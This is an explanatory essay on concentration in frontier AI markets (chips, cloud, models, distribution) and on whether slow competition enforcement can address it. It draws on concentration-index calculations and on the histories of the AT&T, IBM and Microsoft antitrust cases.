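# Whether slow competition enforcement can check concentration in frontier AI

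## What is concentrated in frontier AI, and what competition law can do about it

Competition law, called antitrust law in America, prohibits firms from fixing prices, shutting out rivals by unfair means and gaining market power through mergers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms able to train them. There are few such firms, and some already hold strong positions in cloud computing, internet search or phone software. Competition authorities in America and Europe are trying to work out whether their existing powers can limit this concentration. The main difficulty is time, because a large case against a technology firm often takes five to fifteen years, while developers replace their leading models within months.

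Concentration is the degree to which a few firms control a market, an input or a capability. How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on which of the industry's four layers one measures: the chips that do the calculations, the cloud companies that rent out data centres full of chips, the models that developers train on those chips, or the channels through which the models reach users.

### Who holds each layer

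Nvidia leads in AI chips by every estimate here, though the estimates of its share differ. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, reports industry estimates of around 80% of the high-end data-centre market in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published the same day, gives about three-fifths of AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a similar figure of over 60%, using data up to January 2026. The estimates probably differ because they count different chips. Google and Amazon design chips that they install in their own data centres, and a count of chips on open sale would leave many of these out. Companies that build their products on CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, also tie their code to Nvidia's hardware, and Koh notes that this makes switching a burden even when a rival's chip is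 cheaper or faster.

No firm has a comparable lead in cloud computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market researcher Synergy showing that Amazon held 26% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including much ordinary business computing unrelated to AI. Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google as the largest owner because of the chips Google designs itself.

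Market share in AI models can be measured by users, revenue or the volume of text that customers send through a developer's servers, and a firm that leads on one measure may trail on another. Counting the developers is easier. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the model divisions inside Google and Meta among those at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, is a fifth, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek compete with all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independents, rely on cloud providers for computing power. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, both of which own or back competing models.

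Distribution covers the phones, browsers, search pages, messaging apps and office software where people come across an assistant. The strongest positions in distribution predate AI. Google's Android and Apple's iOS run nearly all the world's smartphones. In August 2024 an American court ruled that Google had monopolised general search through its contracts for default placement, and the judge put Google's share of American queries in 2020 at nearly 90%. According to the law firm Steptoe, Britain has since given Google and Apple Strategic Market Status, which opens both to special rules. Both companies can put their own assistant, or a partner's, in front of very large numbers of people, though this does not guarantee either a particular share of the market for AI assistants.

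### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split among a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. The American agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines set the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800.

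The cloud shares that Haranas reports for the third quarter of 2026 work out as follows.

| Provider | Share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve firms at about 1% each | 12% together | 12 |
| Total | 90% | 1,358 |

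The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms so small that the squares of their market shares add less than ten points. Cloud computing therefore scores about 1,360, well under the American threshold. It has also become slightly less concentrated. The top five firms' contribution fell from 1,435 points to 1,325 in a year, mainly because Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. The combined share of the three leaders barely moved, from 62% to 61%, so that total alone doesn't show the change.

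The result for chips is very different. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million (roughly 65.5% of the total), Google 976,000 (21.6%), AMD 226,000 (5%), Amazon 221,000 (4.9%) and Huawei 132,000 (2.9%). These shares give an index of about 4,800, and Nvidia alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. Peak speed is an imperfect measure of a chip's value to a buyer, but no plausible correction would bring the index near 1,800.

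Even without data on model developers' market shares, the number of firms sets a minimum for the index. A market with *n* firms scores at least 10,000 divided by *n*, the value when all shares are equal. Five firms give at least 2,000 and four at least 2,500. If a court accepted a market for frontier models and included only five developers, that market would count as highly concentrated however evenly they split the customers.

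### Why the choice of market matters so much

Before an authority can calculate market shares, it has to decide which products compete with each other. The standard method is to ask whether a single firm that controlled a given set of products could raise their price by 5 or 10% without losing so many customers that the rise became unprofitable. If it couldn't, the market includes other products too. This test is awkward to apply to AI. Berin, Suzor and Cerione point out in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that it is unsettled whether chips, cloud services and models are separate markets or a single integrated stack, and that the answer will strongly affect how cases are decided.

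Two of the markets a lawyer might plausibly propose are consumer assistants and business access to models. Many people pay nothing for consumer assistants, so a test based on price rises is of little use, and an authority would have to count users or time spent and look for harm in falling quality. Distribution matters a lot in this market, which favours the owners of phones and search engines. In business access, companies pay developers by the amount of text processed, so spending is the natural measure. It is harder to decide whether models that anyone can download and run count as substitutes. If they do, the market has many more suppliers and the concentration index falls.

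Training compute raises a different problem, because rival developers cannot rent the capacity that an owner keeps for its own models. An authority could count all AI chips, only the chips for rent, or only the clusters large enough for a frontier training run, and each narrower count would leave fewer suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories today, but that their share could grow much larger within a few years. The leading chip suppliers also differ by country. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, describes Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers taking over a Chinese market that Nvidia once dominated.

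Whether a merger is presumed harmful can depend on how the market is defined. Under the 2023 guidelines, the presumption applies when a merger adds more than 100 points to the concentration index and leaves it above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Google bought Anthropic, the cloud market index would rise by 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 points, too few to trigger the presumption. In a market of five equal frontier developers, the same deal would add 800 points and leave the index at 2,800, so the presumption would apply.

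### What the law forbids

In America, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to monopolise a market or attempt to. Under the Supreme Court's 1966 ruling in *Grinnell*, monopolisation requires that a firm have monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In Europe, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance (monopoly power, in American terms) is the power to act largely free of competitive pressure. Both systems allow a firm to hold this power, but not to abuse it or to keep it by exclusion, meaning conduct that keeps rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product.

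A market share of 50% creates a presumption of dominance in the EU, according to Steptoe, but may be too low to establish completed monopolisation in America. In the *Alcoa* aluminium case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% enough, 60 or 64% doubtful and 33% plainly insufficient. Later courts have not treated his numbers as fixed lines, but the difference between estimates of Nvidia's share still matters in America. At 80% Nvidia looks like a monopolist under American law, while at 60-odd per cent its lawyers could plausibly argue otherwise. Either figure would create a presumption of dominance in the EU. Amazon's 26% share of cloud computing is far too low in both jurisdictions.

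American law partly makes up for its higher threshold with the offence of attempted monopolisation, which covers firms that do not yet have a monopoly. The plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Article 102 has no equivalent, but it covers exploitation, such as unfair prices, as well as exclusion. However, Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, observes that European enforcers do not use their power against exploitation because they lack case law.

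Merger control differs in that it doesn't require any wrongdoing. Berin and colleagues explain that the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially weaken competition or push a market towards monopoly. The EU's Merger Regulation bars those that would significantly impede effective competition. Both tests involve predicting a deal's effects. Their weak point is that the parties generally have to notify a deal only if it transfers control or reaches a certain size. Caffarra argues that lawyers deliberately structured the large technology firms' investments in AI start-ups as minority stakes without formal control to escape review.

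These rules leave two large gaps. First, a developer that wins most of the market because its model is better has broken no law, however large it becomes. The law allows this because the prospect of winning makes firms invest and improve, and punishing the winner would weaken that incentive. The second gap is oligopoly, a market of a few large firms. If four developers agree to raise their prices together, they have formed an illegal cartel. But if each watches the others and raises its prices because it expects them to do the same, American law offers almost no remedy, because there is no agreement and no single firm has monopoly power. European courts accept that several firms can be dominant together, but the authority must show lasting coordination among them, and it seldom succeeds. Merger control can block a merger that would leave three firms instead of four, but it cannot increase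 the number of firms. Germany has gone somewhat further. Caffarra notes that its competition authority has gained a market investigation power, in a regime that does not depend on dominance in a specific market.

### The tools

Once the law applies, authorities and courts have several instruments, which differ greatly in how soon they take effect.

- A fine is a payment to the state. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can go up to 10% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover. The American government normally seeks a court order in monopolisation cases, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.
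- A structural remedy changes who owns what, through a break-up or the sale of a business.
- A behavioural remedy is an order to act or not act in a certain way, such as sharing data with rivals or ending exclusive contracts. Someone has to supervise it for as long as it lasts.
- Interim measures are binding orders that an authority makes before it has decided the case, to prevent harm that it could not undo later. The Commission needs an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition.
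- Ex-ante rules bind named firms in advance, with no need to prove an abuse first. The main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which selects firms by turnover, market value and number of users. Steptoe warns that its high thresholds may miss fast-growing companies.
- Merger review lets an authority block a deal or attach conditions to it, usually before the firms combine.

### Where the time goes

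An ordinary case passes through six stages: complaint, investigation, decision, appeal, remedy and compliance, though American courts usually settle the remedy before the appeal. It often begins when a rival complains, and months or years can pass before the authority formally opens a case. The investigators then have to define the market, establish dominance, collect internal documents and test the firm's explanation for its conduct. The European Commission has no statutory deadline for this, and it must also send the firm written objections, give it access to the file and hear its defence. The American Justice Department cannot rule on monopolisation itself, so it has to bring the case before a judge, which involves a long exchange of documents and a trial. The Federal Trade Commission, the other American enforcer, can decide a case in its own administrative proceedings, but the firm can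 then appeal to a federal court.

Delay continues after a ruling against a company. In the Google search case, the American court ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies nearly thirteen months later, in September 2025. Appeals can add years in both the United States and Europe. A European decision stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it, whereas an American judge may put an order on hold. Compliance can add further delay, because an order to treat rivals equally leaves the firm to design its own way of complying. If rivals object, the authority has to investigate again while the contested practice continues.

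Much of this delay protects firms against mistaken accusations and helps avoid wrong orders, which could damage products that people value. Deadlines are still possible, as merger review shows. The Commission has 25 working days for a first look at a notified deal and normally 90 more for an in-depth inquiry, although the parties often spend months in talks before the first deadline starts to run. Interim measures also save time by letting authorities act on provisional evidence, and ex-ante rules do so by removing the need to prove an abuse.

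The market can change substantially while a competition case is under way. Josh You finds in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia's output has been growing too, so that figure alone does not establish a shift in market share, but an investigator who relied on chip data from late 2025 would already be using outdated data. The cloud market as a whole doubled in eight quarters, and at that pace it would quadruple during a four-year case.

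An order can come too late in two ways. The market may have tipped, meaning that it has moved to one or two firms and the shift is hard to reverse. By then users have settled and rivals have lost their funding, and ending the unlawful conduct does not bring back the users or the rivals. Or customers may have left for a different product, so that the order regulates something that no longer matters much. Berin and colleagues give a mild example from the Google search case, where the judge cited new competition from generative AI when he spared the company harsher remedies. After going through the options for AI, Caffarra asked, "But will there be time?" The test for each of the cases and tools that authorities have used against technology firms is whether an order can take effect before the position it addresses has become irreversible or irrelevant.

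## The AT&T and IBM cases: patent licensing, a break-up and a dropped suit

The American government brought three large monopolisation suits against technology companies between 1949 and 1974, and each lasted at least seven years. The first, against the telephone company AT&T, ended in 1956 with an order requiring it to license its patents free of charge. A second suit against AT&T, filed in 1974, led to the company's break-up in 1984. The government sued the computer maker IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. Economists have measured how the two AT&T orders affected invention, and historians still disagree about whether the IBM suit achieved anything.

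### The 1956 decree

In the 1950s AT&T owned nearly every part of the American telephone business, in a group known as the Bell System. The group's operating companies ran the lines and bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research from the group's Bell Laboratories. In January 1949 the Justice Department asked a court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The department argued that exclusive supply contracts and refusals to license patents shut out other equipment makers.

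AT&T kept Western Electric. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War and then lobbied to keep the group intact. In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. The case ended on 24 January 1956 in a consent decree, a court order on terms agreed by the government and the defendant. AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who applied, license later ones at reasonable royalties, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left the equipment monopoly in place.

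The decree opened 7,820 patents to licensing, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Only 42% of the opened patents related mainly to telephony. The rest came from wartime work and basic science, and covered fields where Bell sold nothing.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even when the licence is free, so citations give a rough count of follow-on invention. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had received the same number of citations by 1949. Both groups were then cited at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more citations than the others in 1955, the year after AT&T made its offer, and the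 gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

Other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.02 more times a year than the roughly 0.115 expected without the decree, a rise of 17%. Across all 7,820 patents, that comes to a little over 900 extra citations in six years. Small, young firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, did not cite Bell more often after the decree. This check in the study is particularly persuasive because these four companies should also have cited Bell more if its fields had simply become more popular.

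Almost none of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market the suit was about. A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but the operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect any telephone it had not made. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In other industries, such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, Bell did not control the customers, and the decree barred it from entering later.

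Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, doubts that the decree changed much. He argues that it only formalised what AT&T was already doing, since 35 firms had paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell symposium on the transistor in 1952. AT&T bought so much electrical equipment that it stood to gain if its suppliers learned the technology. This is a fair point about the transistor, although AT&T was a defendant at the time and may have had the suit in mind. The argument is weaker for the other patents. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1 to 6% of the net sales price and preferred licensees with patents to offer in exchange, which put small firms at a disadvantage. Small firms responded most once the licences were free.

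### The break-up of 1984

Equipment makers and long-distance companies kept complaining, and the Justice Department sued again in November 1974. By then the Bell System had about a million employees and more than 80% of local service, long-distance service and telephone equipment. The complaint accused it of using its local networks, which every rival needed to reach customers, to keep those rivals out. The trial began in 1981, and AT&T agreed to a second consent decree on 8 January 1982. From 1 January 1984 its local companies became seven independent regional firms. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

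The local companies soon began to buy from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated how the break-up affected invention. They compared 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had taken out at least five patents in the decade before the suit with neighbouring groups in which it had not. The two sets followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors patented 19% more in the Bell groups than the comparison implied (95% confidence interval 7 to 31%). This amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

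Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Laboratories. The study estimates the effect on Bell by comparing it with a weighted blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patenting had tracked Bell's before 1982. By this estimate, Bell's successor companies filed 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24%, but about 16 more heavily cited ones. IBM makes up nearly half of the blend used for the total count, and the government dropped its suit against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement. If IBM patented more freely afterwards, the estimate overstates Bell's decline. Either way, other companies' gains were far larger than Bell's losses. About half of the overall increase came from firms that already held patents in the same technology subclass, which suggests that capable rivals had lacked access to customers.

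Other changes in the early 1980s, such as a new appeals court for patent cases and the arrival of software patents, could also have raised patenting. Watzinger and Schnitzer find that the rise is still 16% when they leave out software and data patents, and that research spending by telecommunications firms also went up. They get a similar result, about 15%, for oil technology after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, though two break-ups are a very small sample.

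Langlois regards the 1984 break-up as deregulation more than antitrust. New firms such as MCI were already using microwave links to compete with the Bell System, and AT&T wanted to escape the 1956 decree so that it could sell computers. His argument is consistent with the patent figures, but it limits how far they apply to other cases. AT&T had a reason to settle that most defendants lack, and the telephone regulator had already begun to force its network open. The regulator had also spent decades trying behavioural remedies, and the study's 19% is an improvement on whatever those had achieved.

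### Did the pending suit restrain IBM?

The Justice Department sued IBM on 17 January 1969, seeking to break up the company. It estimated that IBM took about 70% of annual revenue in general-purpose computers. The trial opened in 1975 and took six years. According to Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), the government's evidence filled 104,000 pages of transcript and IBM called 856 witnesses. On the day AT&T settled, the department dismissed the IBM case as "without merit". The suit produced no order for IBM to obey, so any benefit must have come from what the company did, or avoided doing, because of the suit.

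Wu thinks the benefit was large. His main evidence is unbundling, IBM's decision to charge for software separately from its machines. Until 1969 IBM included programs with its computers at no extra charge, which left little room for companies that wanted to sell software. IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend this practice in court. Its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to unbundle in late 1968, and in June 1969 IBM offered seventeen programs separately.

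Insiders have confirmed the motive. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams, a member of the task force that planned the change, says it was "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit". He thought IBM would otherwise have waited another five years. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, Humphrey, the head of programming at the time, gives a similar account and remembers lawyers warning that it was illegal for a monopolist to tie products together.

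Langlois answers with a different passage from Humphrey, who writes in his memoir that management wanted unbundling "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". Rivals had begun to sell equipment that plugged into IBM's System/360 computers and ran on IBM's free software, and IBM could not charge for that use while the software came with the machine. Langlois concludes that unbundling would have happened anyway and that the legal threat only sped it up. Williams also called the change inevitable, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much a gain of perhaps five years was worth to a new industry.

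The change was also incomplete. IBM did not charge for its operating systems at first, and customers complained loudly that it cut hardware prices by only 3% to reflect the software they no longer received. IBM made the decision before the government sued, in response to the threat of a case and a private suit from the computer maker Control Data. Wu claims that the government's suit then kept IBM from bundling its software again. Showalter (2025) likewise credits enforcement with preserving the separation.

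The evidence on the personal computer is weaker. IBM built its PC in about a year, using an Intel processor and an operating system from Microsoft, then a tiny firm. The licence was non-exclusive, so Microsoft could sell the same system to IBM's competitors. Makers of compatible machines soon took most of the market. Wu accepts that IBM bought outside parts mainly to save time. But an exclusive licence would not have taken longer, and he cites business historians who attribute IBM's restraint partly to fear of antitrust trouble. He adds that IBM turned down a 10% stake in Microsoft in 1986.

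Several facts fit this explanation badly. IBM had offered to buy a competing operating system outright, which seems unlikely if it was afraid to own one. In late 1982, within a year of the dismissal, it bought 12% of Intel. IBM refused the Microsoft stake four years after the case had ended, so it would have had to remain afraid long after the suit. Langlois explains the licence more simply, arguing that hardly anyone at IBM expected small computers to matter. He blames the later collapse of IBM's position on a proprietary redesign in 1987 that customers rejected. Antitrust caution may have contributed to the Microsoft licence, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

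Critics argue that the suit also did harm. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) reports that IBM's market share fell from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982, and that the company cut its prices to win customers back only after the case ended. Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, says that the litigation raised prices for IBM's customers. If so, the suit did restrain IBM, but partly by discouraging it from competing on price, since a company on trial for driving out rivals has good reason not to undercut them. Wu cites a journalist's account that the case also kept executives from analysing competitors and developers from buying a rival's machine to study it.

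### Slow cases with large effects

Delay reduced the value of both AT&T orders. The patents in the 1956 decree had an average of seven and a half years left, and each year of litigation had used up a year in which other firms could have used them under licence. In telephone equipment, the government first sought to separate Western Electric from its captive customers 35 years before the break-up did so.

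Both orders still had large effects, in good part because their design made them hard to evade. An inventor with a free licence could read a published patent and build on it, and the owner had no way to make it work less well. AT&T did slow down its pending applications so that they would be published after the decree's cut-off date and could earn royalties, but this did not affect the thousands of patents already published. After the break-up, the local telephone companies no longer shared an owner with Western Electric and gained nothing by favouring it. Nobody had to inspect their purchasing decisions, although a court still had to enforce the duty of equal access.

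Each order also opened something that other firms could use and that was still valuable when the case ended. This condition is the hardest to meet in frontier AI. Local telephone lines stayed important for decades, and a patent lasted seventeen years. But if a case took seven years, a free licence to the model that led the field at the start would cover a model that developers had since replaced many times. Computing capacity and access to users through phones or search pages should hold their value for longer. The 1956 decree also shows the risk of opening only one input, because a start-up with free access to a model would still need customers.

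A pending suit avoids the problem of delay because it can affect a firm as soon as its lawyers take the threat seriously. Wu believes this requires the government to seek something the firm fears, such as a break-up. But the firm decides which practices to give up, and it may stop cutting prices as readily as it stops using exclusive contracts. The government also cannot choose who benefits. Whatever IBM's reasons for agreeing to the non-exclusive licence, Microsoft benefited most from it, and the Justice Department sued Microsoft for monopolisation in 1998.

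## The Microsoft cases in America and Europe

Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers in the late 1990s. American and European authorities accused Microsoft of using that position to shut out software that threatened Windows and to take over neighbouring markets. The American case centred on the web browser, while the European cases concerned server software, a media player and later the browser. Together, the cases lasted from 1997 to 2013. Both authorities won in court, but their orders did little for the rivals that had complained. Even so, many people believe the American suit gave Google room to grow.

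### The American suit

Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, describe the loop that protected Windows. Users bought Windows because about 70,000 programs ran only on it, and developers kept writing for it because it had the users. Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming technology might have broken this loop. Both were middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system and lets developers write programs for the middleware instead of the operating system. Those programs would run on any computer that had the middleware, so their users would no longer need Windows.

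The government first sought a quick order. A consent decree from an earlier case barred Microsoft from making computer manufacturers take another product in order to get Windows. As *Microsoft after Fifteen Years* (2016) recounts, the Justice Department argued that Microsoft broke this decree by requiring manufacturers to take its browser, Internet Explorer. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson issued a preliminary injunction in December 1997, a provisional order much like interim measures in Europe, but an appeals court reversed it in June 1998. The decree allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products", and the appeal judges thought Windows with a built-in browser qualified if Microsoft could plausibly claim a benefit from combining the two. They also objected that Jackson had given Microsoft no warning of the injunction.

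By then the government had filed a much broader suit. On 18 May 1998 the Justice Department and nineteen states accused Microsoft of protecting its Windows monopoly by tying the browser to Windows and signing exclusive contracts with manufacturers, software developers and internet providers. They also asked for an injunction against shipping Windows 98 with the browser built in. Jackson brought the trial forward instead of holding a hearing on that request.

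In Antitrust's *The Legacy of the Microsoft Case* (2021), a discussion among lawyers and scholars, Andrew Gavil calls this "a fateful decision". Windows 98 went on sale with the browser, and Navigator lost most of its market share before the court could rule. Leah Brannon, another participant, says Navigator's share of browser use fell from over 70% in 1997 to under 20% by November 1999, when Jackson published his findings. AOL had bought Netscape eight months earlier.

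The trial was still fast for a case of this size. Jackson ruled against Microsoft within two years of the complaint, partly because he limited the number of witnesses and took their main testimony in writing. In June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-systems company and an applications company. A year later the appeals court unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its Windows monopoly, but threw out the break-up. Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, and nobody had proved that Navigator or Java would have grown into a real competitor to Windows. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

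The Justice Department, under a new administration, stopped seeking a break-up and settled in November 2001. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement a year later and imposed nearly the same terms in the case of the states that had sought stronger ones. Microsoft had to let manufacturers hide Internet Explorer and install rival browsers without punishment, and it could not pay firms to use its platform software exclusively. These terms addressed most of the conduct that the courts had condemned, but Internet Explorer already had more than 90% of browser use.

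### How protocol licensing was meant to work

Kollar-Kotelly worried that the order would soon be obsolete, because companies were moving their applications from individual PCs to servers, the central computers that store files, check passwords and run printers for a whole office. She therefore put great weight on a clause about communications protocols, the rules for the messages that PCs and servers exchange. The clause was supposed to work in five steps:

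1. Microsoft writes down the protocols that Windows PCs use to communicate with Microsoft's own servers. It counted about a hundred at first.
2. It licenses these descriptions to other software companies on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
3. A competitor uses them to build a server that works with Windows PCs as smoothly as Microsoft's server does.
4. Developers write applications for the competitor's server, as they might once have done for Navigator.
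5. Users can reach those applications from any kind of PC, so they have less need for Windows.

The courts had not found that Microsoft broke the law by withholding protocols. The idea of making Microsoft share them came up in settlement talks after the trial record had closed, so the judge had little evidence about who wanted the information or what they would do with it.

The first step alone took nearly nine years. Microsoft had working code, but few written descriptions that an outsider could follow. In August 2002 it delivered more than 5,000 pages of documentation, written by ten technical writers. Only four companies had taken licences by July 2003, and the government pressed Microsoft to lower its royalties, simplify its terms and improve the documentation.

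A technical committee of three independent software experts judged the text. Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid the committee's costs and had to give it access to staff and source code. The committee could investigate complaints and advise the government, but only the government could ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court in the Google search case later ordered a similar body.

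In 2005 the committee's engineers began to write small test programs from the documentation. They reasoned that this should be easy if the documentation was good enough, but it was very hard, because a program has to send messages in the right order, handle every error code and cope with several protocols at once. The engineers reported each gap or mistake to Microsoft, which had between seven and 32 days to fix it. By February 2006 they had reported over 1,000 problems and Microsoft had resolved 300. Microsoft was also building a tool to check the documentation against live network traffic, but the plan proved too ambitious and the company scaled it back.

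In May 2006 Microsoft concluded that fixing problems one at a time had failed and began rewriting much of the documentation. The following year it found ten protocols that it should have included from the start. The court extended this part of the judgment from 2007 to 2009 and then to 2011. By the end, more than 400 people were working on the documentation, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft’s Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011). The committee found so many new problems just before its deadline for reporting them that 6,018 remained open on the last day of 2010. By mid-April the two sides had cut that to fewer than 500, and the department accepted that the text was complete enough. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011, almost thirteen years after the suit began.

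### Did anyone want the protocols?

Page and Childers call the programme a failure. By mid-2007 only 29 companies had taken the royalty-bearing licences, and just six of those licences covered general server software. None of the resulting products looked capable of challenging Windows. They argue that most developers had no use for the protocols at any price, since they could rely on open industry standards or add their own software to the PC. A company hoping to replace Windows would be especially reluctant to depend on a Microsoft licence. They also blame the technical committee, which had no budget limit and no product to sell, for demanding a perfection that no commercial firm would pay for.

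This criticism is persuasive about the fifth step, but less so about demand in general. In 2007 the documentation was still incomplete, and few companies would plan a product around it while Microsoft was rewriting it. Microsoft put the text online for free in February 2008, and by 2011 people had downloaded the documents more than 574,000 times. Formal take-up stayed low, with 49 licensees, 24 of them selling products, but many protocols needed no licence.

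The volunteers who write Samba, free software that lets other servers share files with Windows PCs, wanted Microsoft's documentation but could not pay a royalty on every copy. In December 2007 they obtained the European documentation for a single payment of €10,000. It helped Samba work alongside Windows, which is useful to customers but does not reduce their need for Windows.

Gavil and First (2014), in *The Microsoft Antitrust Cases*, also conclude from the litigation that effective remedies are hard to obtain, but they view the case itself more favourably. In the 2021 discussion, Gavil praises the appeal ruling for showing that a court could apply old law to a new industry. He suggests that the ruling may have mattered more as a precedent than for its effect on competition in desktop operating systems. Later prosecutors have relied on it heavily, including in the American search case against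 Google.

### Europe's orders on servers and the media player

Sun complained to the European Commission in December 1998 that Microsoft would not tell it how Windows communicated with Microsoft's servers. The Commission took more than five years to decide. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding this information and by tying its Media Player to Windows. It fined the company €497 million (Directions on Microsoft, 2007) and ordered it to license the information and to offer a version of Windows without the player.

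In December 2004 the EU's Court of First Instance refused Microsoft's request to suspend the orders during its appeal. The duty to license therefore applied throughout the appeal, but rivals still couldn't get adequate documentation at a reasonable price. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million for the poor documentation. The court upheld both findings of abuse in September 2007, but struck down the wide powers the Commission had given the trustee who monitored compliance.

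The other dispute was over price. Microsoft had originally asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone. A month after it lost in court, it cut the charge to a flat €10,000, which Samba paid. The Commission fined it a further €899 million in 2008 for the earlier prices, and the court reduced this to €860 million in 2012. The Commission had required reasonable terms without saying what they were, and Gore and van Rooijen (2021) point out in *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy* that it took eight years from the original decision to settle whether Microsoft's terms were reasonable.

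Market share figures do not clearly show that the European Commission's 2004 order, which required Microsoft to give rivals interoperability information, weakened its hold on office servers. The Commission put Microsoft's share at 35 to 40% when the investigation began in 1999, about 60% at the time of the decision and 70 to 75% in 2007. Another measure, based on revenue from low-cost servers, shows a smaller rise, from 60% in 2002 to 68% in 2009, while the share of servers running the free operating system Linux nearly doubled to over a fifth. Microsoft might have gained even more without the order, and better access may have helped some Linux suppliers. The order came too late for Novell, which had led the market in the mid-1990s and withdrew its server system in 2011. By then businesses were also beginning to replace office servers with cloud services.

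The media player order failed more quickly. Microsoft released the required version, Windows XP N, in June 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Cites ‘Errors’ by EU Antitrust Panel* reports that, by Microsoft's count, XP N made up 0.005% of XP sales in Europe. No manufacturer had shipped a computer with it. Microsoft told the court that nobody wanted the product. A lawyer for its rivals replied that the lack of sales proved Microsoft's power, because manufacturers had chosen among different players before Microsoft tied its own to Windows.

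Both explanations are plausible, but the order was unlikely to work either way. Microsoft could still sell the full version at the same price as XP N, so a manufacturer that chose XP N paid the same for fewer features. Microsoft could therefore comply fully and keep the advantage that the order was meant to remove.

### The first browser choice screen

In 2007, nearly a decade after the American suit on the same subject, the Norwegian browser maker Opera complained to the Commission that Microsoft was tying Internet Explorer to Windows. This time the Commission made no formal finding of abuse and instead accepted binding commitments from Microsoft in December 2009. Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a choice screen, a menu of several browsers, for five years.

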